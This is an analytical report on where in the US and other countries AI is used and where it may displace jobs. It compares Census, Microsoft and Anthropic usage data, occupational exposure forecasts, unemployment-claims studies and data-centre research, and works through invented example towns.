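The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any function in the past two weeks. Wink (2026), in *The cities using AI the most aren’t the ones building it*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 17.2% to 24.6% in ten months. It rose in 22 of the 24 large metropolitan areas that had figures from a year earlier, and fell only in St. Louis and Riverside, California. Denver and Phoenix led with about 36% each, followed by Washington with 34.8%. San Francisco was in the middle, and New York and Los Angeles were near the bottom.

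This order seems to be new. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report*, with data through 2024, still had San Francisco, Boston and Seattle among the leaders in business use of AI.

New York ranks low on the Census Bureau's share of firms using AI, even though Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro found that firms in expensive cities spend more on information technology per worker. Both can be true because the Census Bureau's share counts a corner shop and a bank's headquarters equally and records only whether a firm used AI at all. A few large New York employers could hand more clerical work to AI than all of Denver's firms combined, and New York would still rank near the bottom.

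Microsoft counts people instead of firms. Its data, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, show which users spend time on the main AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these data to estimate AI use in every US county. They located users by their internet addresses and blended each county's figure with those of its neighbours, its state, and counties with a similar age mix and degree of urbanisation. They then adjusted for phones and internet access, and scaled the results to match Microsoft's national estimate.

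An estimated 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, compared with 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Young people account for part of this pattern. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of residents aged 18 to 24, and many are college towns. Even among counties with similar incomes and ages, use is higher where more people work in professional services, information, health care or finance, and lower where more work in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) offers trust as another explanation. More than half of urban respondents think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with fewer than 40% of rural ones.

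The rural figures rest on less evidence than the map suggests. Harding County in New Mexico has 635 residents, so its estimate comes almost entirely from neighbouring counties and the general pattern in similar ones. Misra and colleagues tested their model by leaving out one state at a time and predicting its larger counties from the rest of the country. The predictions missed the full estimates by two percentage points on average. That is a good result, but the predictions and the full estimates both use Microsoft's data. If rural people who use AI mostly do so on phones those data don't cover, and the adjustment for phones is too small, the test would not reveal it.

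Texas is ahead of California on Microsoft's measure, 35.4% to 34.1% (Fortune, 2026). Among countries, too, AI is not always used most where it is built. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st even though the leading AI companies are based there. By the second quarter the US share had reached 33.0%, but its rank had not changed, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

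The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is growing in percentage points but has hardly changed as a ratio. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimated use in late 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, so the gap had widened from 10.6 to 12.6 points. The northern share was still about 1.8 times the southern one because both had grown at nearly the same rate.

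### How Anthropic's index measures use

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, measures how much people use it, which is different from how many people do. Its index for a US state is:

index = state's share of US Claude use ÷ state's share of the US working-age population

Anthropic's index divides a state's share of Claude use by its share of working-age Americans, so a state with 1% of the use and 2% of the people has an index of 0.5. In September 2025 the index ranged from 3.82 in Washington, D.C., to 0.21 in Mississippi, an 18-fold difference. Microsoft counts each user once, but a programmer who works with Claude all day can add as much to Anthropic's index as dozens of occasional users. Washington's lead probably also includes people who commute from Maryland or Virginia and use Claude at offices in the city.

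Anthropic tracks the gap between states by adding up their Claude use per person and calculating the top five states' share of the total. If people everywhere used Claude equally, any five states would have about 10%. In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the top five states' share fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026.

The pace then slowed, with the share of the top ten states falling only from 40% to 38% between November and February. Anthropic now estimates that the states will reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, compared with two to five in its previous report. The five-year figure comes from a model that weights the states, and the nine-year figure from one that doesn't. An estimate that changes this much after one more sample is a weak basis for planning. Across countries, the share of the top 20 rose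 from 45% to 48%.

Some of the convergence between states may be temporary. Anthropic sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February, when its Super Bowl advertisements were bringing in many first-time users. In the same months, programmers were moving work from the chat app to the API, which lets software call Claude directly. A comparison based on the app alone would record this as a decline in use in states with many programmers. Anthropic later replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling, but the report that introduced the change did not update the convergence estimate.

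| Source | What it measures | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported by Wink | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Denver and Phoenix, about 36% | New York and Los Angeles, near the bottom of the large areas |
| Misra and colleagues (Microsoft) | Working-age people who use AI | Washington area, almost 40% | Pittsburgh, just over 25%, lowest of the 35 largest areas |
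| Anthropic | Claude use relative to working-age population | Washington, D.C., 3.82 | Mississippi, 0.21 |

### What one company's users cannot show

Claude's users differ from the general population. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of them in 2026 and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Women made up 12% of respondents, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of all US workers. People who answer surveys may differ from other users, but computing jobs account for a similar share of Claude use. An index based on Claude's users therefore partly reflects where programmers live, and a town full of teachers who use ChatGPT would score close to zero.

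Other sources avoid this problem but have their own gaps. Microsoft's data cover several companies' services, but mostly their use on computers. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, relies on web traffic data from the firm Similarweb, which cover many chatbots but would miss AI that runs inside other software.

That omission matters for job losses. Suppose Millden's insurer buys a system that settles claims automatically and runs it from its head office. If nobody in Millden opens a chatbot, every map of users would show the town hardly using AI, even as its clerks lose their jobs. Such a case is likely because, in Anthropic's data, requests that reach Claude through other software are far more likely than chats to hand over a whole task, and they include automated support for payment and billing problems. The use of AI that is most likely to replace workers may therefore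 be the least visible in data on the places where they work.

### Why equal use would not mean equal gains

Even if every region used AI equally by 2035, regions that started late might gain less from it for some time, because practice may improve users' results. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was 3 points when it compared users who brought the same kind of task, and 4 when it also allowed for country, model and purpose. Claude judged which conversations succeeded. People who found it useless had mostly left before Anthropic took its sample, which makes long-standing users look better than they are.

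The newest users also devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, such as recipes or sports scores, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Suppose Larkport and Millden each have 10,000 conversations with Claude a week, but Larkport's users joined a year ago and Millden's joined this month. Larkport would have about 6,200 conversations a week for work or study and Millden about 5,600, although a map of use would colour them the same.

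What firms can do with AI varies even more between countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supplies, internet connections, data, skills and management among the reasons access to AI does not raise productivity or create jobs. Anthropic also found that people in poorer countries hand whole tasks to Claude more often than people in richer ones, even after allowing for differences in the mix of tasks. These data do not show whether the same holds between regions of one country, but if it does, a poorer region could use AI as much as a richer one while AI replaced more of its workers and assisted fewer.

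## Forecasts of which places' jobs AI could replace

Forecasters start with the work people do in each place, because counts of AI use can miss the software most likely to replace workers.

### How forecasters score a place

Several of the best-known maps use the same ratings, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues produced in 2023 for the tasks in each American occupation. According to the OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), they counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Writing an online shop's order confirmation emails is one example.

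The second step averages the ratings of each occupation's tasks to get its exposure. The third step weights each occupation by its share of local jobs:

local exposure = sum over occupations of (share of local jobs × the occupation's exposure)

Take Larkport, the invented software city, and Forgeham, an invented factory town.

| | Exposure of the occupation | Share of Larkport's jobs | Share of Forgeham's jobs |
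|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| Clerks | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Machine operators | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Other service workers | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Average exposure of the place** | | **42%** | **22%** |
| **Workers with at least half of their tasks exposed** | | **50%** | **15%** |

Larkport's average is 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 42%. Larkport is about twice as exposed as Forgeham by this average, but more than three times as exposed by the share of highly exposed workers. Some published maps use the average and others use the share, so percentages from different maps often can't be compared. Both measures assume that a clerk in Forgeham does the same work as a clerk in Larkport.

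Real scores use hundreds of occupations. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* shows the calculation for Abilene, Texas. The 50 chief executives there have an exposure of 0.63, so they add 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by 63,940 workers gives a score of 0.50.

### From factory towns to office cities

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine physical and clerical work, and it threatened small industrial towns in the American South and Midwest more than big cities. In 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* found the opposite pattern for generative AI. The technology could affect half or more of the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, were also among the less exposed cities.

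The gap between city and country is smaller than the gap between different kinds of city. San Jose and Las Vegas, both metropolitan, differ by 12 points, while metropolitan counties average 35% and other counties 30%. Brookings presents these percentages as shares of workers above the halfway mark, but its method note seems to describe an average, like Larkport's 42%.

Across OECD countries, the share of workers whose jobs are highly exposed ranges from 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London. Much of that range reflects differences between rich and poorer countries, since a country's most exposed region is on average only 1.6 times as exposed as its least exposed one. The figures also depend on what software is assumed to exist. With the chat tools of 2023, only about 1% of OECD workers were highly exposed. The share rises to 39% when the OECD adds tasks that new software built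 on the same models could speed up.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, published a separate set of scores in 2026. It rated almost 2,900 skills and used each area's job advertisements to estimate the share of skills employers want that generative AI could change. San Jose came first with 59%, followed by Seattle with 57%, Washington with 54%, San Francisco with 53% and Austin with 52%. The lowest of the 386 areas, Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania, scored about 40%. The average was 44%, so most areas scored near the bottom of the range and a few hubs scored much higher.

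Indeed's ranking supports the Brookings pattern more strongly than the OECD's does, because Brookings and the OECD used the same task ratings. But Indeed scores places by their mix of job advertisements, so if AI leads software companies to stop advertising for programmers, San Jose's mix will shift towards nurses and cooks, and its score will fall just when its programmers are in most trouble.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of wages paid for skills that AI tools can already perform. In technology jobs, these skills accounted for 2.2% of national wages, with the highest shares in Washington state, Virginia and California. In administrative, financial and professional work, they accounted for another 11.7%. This share was spread over every state and was higher in Delaware and South Dakota than in California. In Tennessee, the figures were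 1.3% for technology and 11.6% for office work, much of it in offices that support factories and supply chains.

Forgeham's clerks are in this second group, and a town that prepares only for factory robots could overlook them. The evidence for the office figure is thinner, though. Chopra and colleagues compared their technology scores with data on the use of Claude and found that 69% of states fell into the same group on both, but they had no such check for office work.

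### Towns that live on back offices

Call centres and outsourced offices do much of the routine work that these forecasters consider easiest to replace. Brookings names call centres, customer service lines and human resources teams, and Digital Planet adds claims processing and shared services (offices that handle accounts or payroll for a whole company). The workers often have few resources if they lose their jobs. According to the San Francisco Fed's *State Data on Lower-Income Workers and Exposure to AI*, people from lower-income households who have highly exposed jobs are more likely than average to work in office and administrative support.

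An average score can understate the risk to such a town. If clerks with an exposure of 60% hold Millden's 6,000 insurance jobs, and its other 14,000 workers have an exposure of 20%, the town scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32%, well below Larkport. But most of Millden's exposed workers have the same employer, so a single decision could end thousands of jobs in a year. Larkport's exposed workers are spread across hundreds of employers, which will adopt AI at different speeds.

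That decision will probably depend on how quickly the insurer adopts AI, wherever it has its headquarters. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) makes a related adjustment for remote workers in five US metropolitan areas. Many people who live around San Francisco work for firms in places that adopt AI more slowly, and allowing for this lowers the area's 2027 score for financial jobs by 16.8%. A similar adjustment could raise Millden's score, because the insurer may use a lot of AI even if the town uses little.

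### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of US workers. It has four components:

- the savings that a typical worker in the occupation could spend quickly, after unsecured debts and without counting a home, car or business;
- how well the occupation's skills fit other jobs, with more weight on jobs that the government expects to grow;
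- how densely employment clusters in the areas where the occupation's workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The four count equally, and the result is a rank from 0 to 100. Marketing managers and general secretaries have almost the same exposure to AI (60% and 59%), but the managers rank 100 and the secretaries rank 14.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of them have clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% are women. The cut-off matters for towns like Millden because the 6.1 million excludes all 229,000 insurance claims clerks, who rank at the 30th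 percentile, just above the bottom quarter.

Manning and Aguirre then calculated the share of workers in these vulnerable occupations in 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares were in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities, state governments and regional service centres employ many clerks and secretaries, who make up a large share of the workers in a small town. San Jose (2.9%), Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%) were below the average of 3.9%.

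The share of workers in vulnerable occupations varies only modestly between places. In nine areas out of ten it is between 3.1% and 5.2%, or between 620 and 1,040 people in a town with 20,000 jobs. Large cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers, so a programme limited to the towns with the highest shares would miss most of them.

However, the map probably understates the trouble in small towns. The index gives every secretary in the country the same score, including for density, although a secretary in Laramie has far fewer potential employers than one in New York. The map shows where low-scoring occupations cluster, but not how hard it is to find work in each place.

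Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, questions other choices, including the equal weights and the exclusion of housing, which is many families' main form of saving. Leaving housing out seems right for a town like Millden, where house prices could fall along with jobs.

A more serious problem is that the index is based on studies of fairly isolated layoffs, in which one firm cut jobs while similar jobs elsewhere survived. It rates a claims clerk as adaptable if her skills would suit, for example, a payroll office. But payroll clerks are themselves 50% exposed, and AI could shrink both occupations at once. Manning and colleagues accept that the number of jobs available may then matter more than any of the worker's own characteristics.

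### From exposure to lost jobs

None of these scores predicts displacement. Papanikolaou explains why with two examples. Automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did, and demand for them collapsed. A tool that fills in an economist's expense reports leaves more time for other work, which may make economists more valuable to employers. Demand can therefore rise for one occupation and fall for another with the same average exposure, depending on whether AI speeds up a few tasks a great deal or all of them a little. Even when demand for an occupation grows, employers may replace experienced workers with newcomers who know the new tools.

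Digital Planet nevertheless tried to forecast losses in its March 2026 report, "Wired Belts". Its central estimate is that AI will put 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs at risk within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Durham, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor are among the 25 cities with the highest predicted percentage losses. Places that depend on manufacturing and other physical work, such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, have some of the lowest. Many of the states expected to be most affected are also the most active in writing AI laws.

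The method has five steps:

1. The researchers measure how often people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to automate each kind of work, relative to how common that work is in the economy.
2. They assume that AI already does 25% of the most automated kind, and scale the others to match.
3. They move every task along the same S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A task that is 1% automated today ends at 60%, and one at 10% ends at 94%.
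4. They convert lost tasks into lost jobs with a formula that David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from US employment over recent decades.
5. They reduce the losses for physical jobs, to zero for the most physical, and apply the result for each occupation to local employment.

The second and third steps determine most of the total, and both depend on numbers the researchers chose. If AI does only 5% of the most automated work today, a task modelled at 1% would start at 0.2%, and the same move along the curve would take it to about 23% instead of 60%. According to the methodology, distance along the curve has no fixed relation to calendar years, so the "two to five years" in the headline is a separate judgement.

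The ranking of places is less sensitive to these choices than the total, but it has its own bias. Programmers make up a large share of Claude's users, which pushes up the predicted losses in places like San Jose, while call centres that companies automate through their own software may hardly appear in the data. The forecast applies one national loss rate to each occupation, although firms in expensive cities have more reason to replace routine office workers. It also leaves out jobs that AI creates. Since AI companies do much of their hiring in the hubs, San Jose could lose the largest share of its jobs to AI and still gain jobs overall.

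### Whether the losses would fall outside the hubs

These forecasts give little reason to expect job losses mainly outside the hubs. Brookings, Indeed and Digital Planet all rank San Jose at or near the top. Only the Iceberg Index ranks some states without large technology sectors above California, and their lead is in office work.

The idea is more plausible as a claim about harm. Suppose 10 of every 100 workers in Larkport lose their jobs, and each loses $20,000 in pay before finding similar work. In Millden, only 6 of every 100 lose their jobs, but each loses $50,000. The total loss per 100 workers is then $200,000 in Larkport and $300,000 in Millden. There is some reason to expect displaced workers in hubs to lose less each, because they tend to have more adaptive capacity, including more savings and more employers nearby.

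Studies disagree, though, about how well educated workers recover from losing a job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3%, apparently because the graduates' skills were tied to their old firms. They also cite Swedish research that found smaller losses among the better educated. If the first result applies better to AI, San Jose's programmers may be less safe than we would expect from their savings. College towns could do badly either way, because they employ both the specialists whom Digital Planet expects to lose work and the clerks who would find it hardest to recover.

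### How robots could change the map again

Exposure scores go out of date as AI improves, and better robots could completely change which places are most exposed. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, scored 774 US occupations by how closely the abilities they need match 16 things that robots might do, such as gripping objects or crossing rough ground. Pile-driver operators scored highest, and truck drivers and logging workers were near the top. Most of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations were university teaching jobs, but the group also included telemarketers, whose work is among the easiest for a chatbot to take over. Robotics exposure was higher in occupations with lower wages and less education, the reverse of the pattern for generative AI.

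Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound because the scores leave out cost, safety rules and what robots can do today. A job can score high without being likely to disappear, as with airline pilots, who rank 14th. But if robots learn to handle unfamiliar objects and places, Forgeham would become one of the more exposed towns. Digital Planet's forecast, which treats physical jobs as protected, would then be most wrong about the places it now ranks as safest.

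## Local records of jobs, wages and growth since 2023

Forecasters expect some of the heaviest pressure on jobs in the cities that build AI, and records since 2023 partly support this. Many technology workers around San Francisco and Seattle have lost their jobs, even as nearby AI companies hire. It is much harder to show that AI caused these losses, because interest rates rose and companies reversed their pandemic hiring in the same years.

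### San Francisco gains jobs but not in technology

At the end of 2025, total employment in San Francisco and San Mateo counties was still nearly 50,000 below its earlier peak. PNC's *Regional Economics Analysis San Francisco February 2026* (2026) attributed almost all of the decline to technology-related industries. Axios reported in April 2026 that San Francisco had lost roughly 30,000 tech jobs in three years, while the leading AI companies were hiring aggressively. Those companies compete for a small number of highly skilled people, so their growth does little to help laid-off workers such as software testers.

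Total employment has since turned up, though the timing depends on the source. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal (2026), the two counties lost 3,400 jobs in the year to November 2025. Later data from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *All Employees* (2026) show average gains of 1,900 jobs a month in the last quarter of 2025 and 2,600 a month in the three months to January. Employment can fall over a year and still grow at the end of it, and statisticians also revise early estimates. Axios reported in August that by June 2026 the wider San Francisco area had 14,500 more jobs than a year before and an unemployment rate of 4.1%, just below the national rate.

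It is unclear whether the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, is also recovering. In May, *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026), from the San Francisco Controller's Office, reported that information jobs in the two counties were growing year over year and suggested that tech hiring might have reached its lowest point. But in the larger metropolitan area, which includes Oakland, information jobs fell from 131,100 in March to 127,400 in July, according to FRED.

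Leisure and hospitality led job gains in the two counties over the year to March. Restaurant spending by highly paid AI staff, a local multiplier effect, could explain this, but so could the return of tourists after the pandemic. In March, hotel revenue reached its 2019 level for the first time since the pandemic began.

San Francisco's housing costs have risen much faster than its employment. In its August report, the city Controller's Office attributed San Francisco's accelerating growth mainly to AI investment. Asking rents rose 14% between March and July, and house prices were growing at double-digit annual rates while prices fell across California. For a tenant who spends a third of her take-home pay on rent, a 14% increase cancels out a 4.7% raise, and few hotel workers are likely to have had a raise that large in four months. Asking rents apply to new leases, so tenants who stay in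 their apartments may not face the increase yet, but anyone who moves to the city for work pays it at once.

### Seattle's laid-off workers

Seattle has had a similar slump in technology. *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges* (Clarridge, 2026) reports state figures for King County, which includes the city. Employment in the information sector fell by 12.4% after December 2022, compared with 8.3% across Washington State. Between September 2022 and September 2026, online advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs fell by 44%, while the number of potential applicants in the state's unemployment system rose from 900 to 3,747.

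These figures weaken one reason to expect displaced workers in hubs to recover quickly. Having many employers nearby helps a programmer much less if they all stop hiring at once.

Losses of tech jobs may also put other people out of work. A study that the Washington Technology Industry Association commissioned estimates that each tech job supports three others in the state. If each lost tech job eliminated three others, the 14,500 information jobs that Washington lost by September 2026 would have led to the loss of another 43,500. The true figure is probably lower, because an industry association has an interest in a high estimate and laid-off workers can keep spending from their savings for a while.

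### The rest of the country

Unemployment on the West Coast was high in the spring of 2026, and not only in places with many AI jobs. Washington State's rate was 5.2% in April, up 0.7 percentage points in a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Oregon's rate was also 5.2%, according to Z100 Portland's *Oregon Adds Jobs, Unemployment Unchanged* (2026). California's was 5.0%, but local rates differed widely, with 3.7% in Orange County, 8.1% around Fresno and 16.5% in El Centro, according to figures the California Employment Development Department (2026) published in May. Fresno and El Centro are farming areas where unemployment was high long before generative AI.

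Changes over time are therefore more useful than levels, but they do not closely match AI exposure either. Among states, unemployment rose most in the year to April in Connecticut (1.2 points) and Florida (1.1 points). AI could help explain the rise in Connecticut, which has a large insurance industry, but it fits Florida less well. In the year to June, unemployment fell in 27 large metropolitan areas and rose in 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Raleigh, North Carolina, tied for the lowest rate, 3.1%, although it is next to Durham, which Digital Planet ranks among the cities most at risk.

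The American Communities Project, which sorts US counties into 15 types, found a broader weakening. Chinni (2026), in *Unemployment Woes Spreading Across Urban and Rural America*, reports that unemployment rose in 12 of the types between January 2025 and January 2026, including places with many well-educated workers. Chinni found that by March, unemployment was up from a year earlier in only six types, but the number of people employed had fallen in all 15.

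Employment can fall without much change in unemployment because people who move away, retire or stop looking for work are not counted among the local unemployed. Suppose a city has 200,000 residents in work and 10,000 looking for it, an unemployment rate of 4.8%. If 6,000 of those in work lose their jobs and stay and look for new ones, the rate rises to 7.6%. If they all move away instead, it rises only to 4.9%. San Francisco and San Mateo counties had the lowest unemployment rates in California in November 2025 even though they had lost jobs over the year.

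The Washington, D.C., area had about 100,500 fewer jobs in May 2026 than a year earlier, a loss of roughly 3%. That figure adds up the three parts of the area that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports separately. Unemployment rose only from 3.9% to 4.1% in the year to June. Federal workforce cuts are a more obvious cause of the job losses than AI. But Washington also leads the country in AI use on both Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures, so a simple comparison of AI use with job losses would make the area look like strong evidence of displacement.

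### California's unemployment claims

The best local evidence on AI and layoffs comes from California, where researchers can see the former occupation of each person who claims unemployment insurance. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) scores each claimant's former job for AI exposure, using the same task ratings as many of the exposure maps and a second measure of how often people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. It then tracks monthly claims from the most exposed quarter of scores, a group that includes software developers and customer service representatives.

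Statewide, they found no surge in claims from highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Bay Area, however, claims from occupations with high Claude use rose by more than 50% and were still elevated in May 2026 compared with the rest of the state.

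A large local increase can easily go unnoticed in a state total. If a fifth of California's highly exposed claims came from the Bay Area, a 50% rise there would raise the state total by only 10%, which could be mistaken for a normal seasonal change.

Hyman and colleagues also tested whether their data would show layoffs related to AI, using six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to it. Claims from former staff ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped in the week they took effect, mostly among people in highly exposed jobs. About 58% of the affected workers claimed within ten weeks. The method therefore detects large layoffs but misses many people who find work quickly, do not qualify or never apply.

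The cause of the Bay Area increase is less clear. Claimants' average exposure to AI there began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out and peaked in mid-2023, when few companies could have replaced many workers with AI. The end of the pandemic hiring boom fits that timing better than AI does. Hyman and colleagues argue that the boom's end is a weaker explanation for claims that were still high in 2025 and 2026, and they think AI played a role in those years. But because programmers use Claude so heavily, a measure based on Claude use will count almost any slump in software as a rise in AI-exposed claims.

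AI could also lead to layoffs without taking over anyone's work. Bay Area tech layoffs passed 10,000 in the first half of 2026, and economists cited in *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* (Cao, 2026) blame both earlier overhiring and heavier investment in AI. A company that lays off 500 workers to pay for computer chips does so because of AI, but AI has not displaced them in the usual sense. Their unemployment claims look the same as those of workers whose jobs AI took over.

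The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows no sign that the problem has since spread. In October 2026, unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations across California averaged about 49,800 a month, 1.3% fewer than the month before.

### Young workers and the other explanations

Unemployment claims data probably miss one of the groups most affected. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found that employment in highly exposed occupations fell only among younger workers. This was mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as new graduates do. People who have never had a job cannot claim unemployment benefits. If AI reduces entry-level hiring in Larkport, the town's claims may hardly change while its graduates move back in with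 their parents in Millden.

Remote work is another possible explanation for unemployment among young graduates. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026) reports that the New York Fed considers it a driving force. An account by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources attributes 64% of the increase since the pandemic to remote work, and the increase began before generative AI was in wide use. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among more experienced graduates.

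Jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, are often also highly exposed to AI, which complicates comparisons between places. A city with many such jobs could have rising youth unemployment and a high exposure score even if AI had not affected its labour market.

Interest rates seem to explain a smaller part of the pattern. Meng and Chen describe a study by Tucker that compares detailed industries within states, which brings it closer to a local estimate than the national studies. It found a 12.4% decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that decline to monetary policy, which leaves most of it to AI and other causes. Meng and Chen also found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed, so young workers in these occupations may do badly whenever companies become cautious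 about hiring.

### Falling wages in central Beijing

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on wages within a single city. They collected 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, had five AI models rate how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI, and averaged the ratings by neighbourhood. Exposure was highest in the central technology, finance and business districts and lowest on the outskirts.

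They then used difference-in-differences to compare how wages changed after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods that had been more or less exposed in 2018. A neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed than average had wages about 13% lower after the release than it would otherwise have had. The estimate grew to about 14% when they allowed for the pandemic, the property slump and tighter regulation of technology companies. To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, and only two shuffles gave a more extreme estimate.

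The effect was largest in 2023, at about 17.5%. In 2024 it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that workers had begun to adjust, but a temporary slump in the city's technology companies would also fade. Several other details weaken the case for AI as the cause:

- Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.
- OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so few Beijing offices are likely to have used it in the first months after its release.
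- A second method, a shift-share design, gave a negative effect too, but it failed the researchers' own check that more and less exposed neighbourhoods had been following similar trends beforehand.

The study is also about neighbourhoods, which are much smaller than local labour markets. An analyst may live on the outskirts and work in the centre, so lower pay in a central office district can reduce incomes far from it. Still, if the estimate is right, Beijing's wage losses were greatest in the districts where AI work is concentrated, contrary to the fear that losses will fall on distant towns.

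### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Many national studies have found no clear link between AI exposure and employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how much job loss could have happened without those studies detecting it. They assumed that an occupation's employment falls in proportion to its use of AI:

fall in employment = q × share of the occupation's work time done with AI

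The number q measures how strongly AI use reduces employment. Meng and Chen derived a benchmark for it from surveys of American workers, who reported spending 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours on generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026 and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours as a result. Each hour with AI therefore saved about 0.36 hours, so q would be 0.36 if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts.

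Meng and Chen then re-estimated a well-known Yale Budget Lab comparison that had found no clear effect. The result was compatible with any q up to 0.39. In an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI, employment would fall by 3.6% if all the saved time became job cuts, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 3.9%. A second comparison was compatible with a q of up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35. These studies might therefore have reported no clear effect even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts.

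The data are compatible with losses as large as these limits, but also with no losses. The limits assume that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. The benchmark also leaves out software that works without an employee, as an automatic claims system in Millden would, so the largest possible losses may exceed it.

The same problem is worse for comparisons between places. Suppose workers in Larkport do 8% of their work with AI and those in Millden 4%. Full conversion would cut employment by about 2.9% in Larkport and 1.4% in Millden. Job growth can ordinarily differ between cities by as much as that gap of roughly 1.4 points. In 2025, job growth in San Francisco was a full point below the national rate, according to PNC, and the Washington area then lost about 3% of its jobs in a year. Comparing hundreds of areas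 averages out much of this variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of the end of the tech hiring boom, which hit exposed places in particular.

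## Statistical studies of counties that host data centres

A data centre has a known location and opening date, so its local effects are easier to measure than those of AI software that thousands of offices adopt at different speeds. Three teams published national studies of US host counties in 2026. All three found that data centres bring some jobs, but their estimates for a typical host county range from 100 or 200 to several thousand.

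The main difficulty for these studies is that developers choose their counties carefully. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that private employment in future host counties grew 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8% in other counties. Using ordinary difference-in-differences, they estimated that data centres raised employment by 15%. The estimate fell to about 4% when they compared each host with a mix of counties whose employment had followed the same path before the opening.

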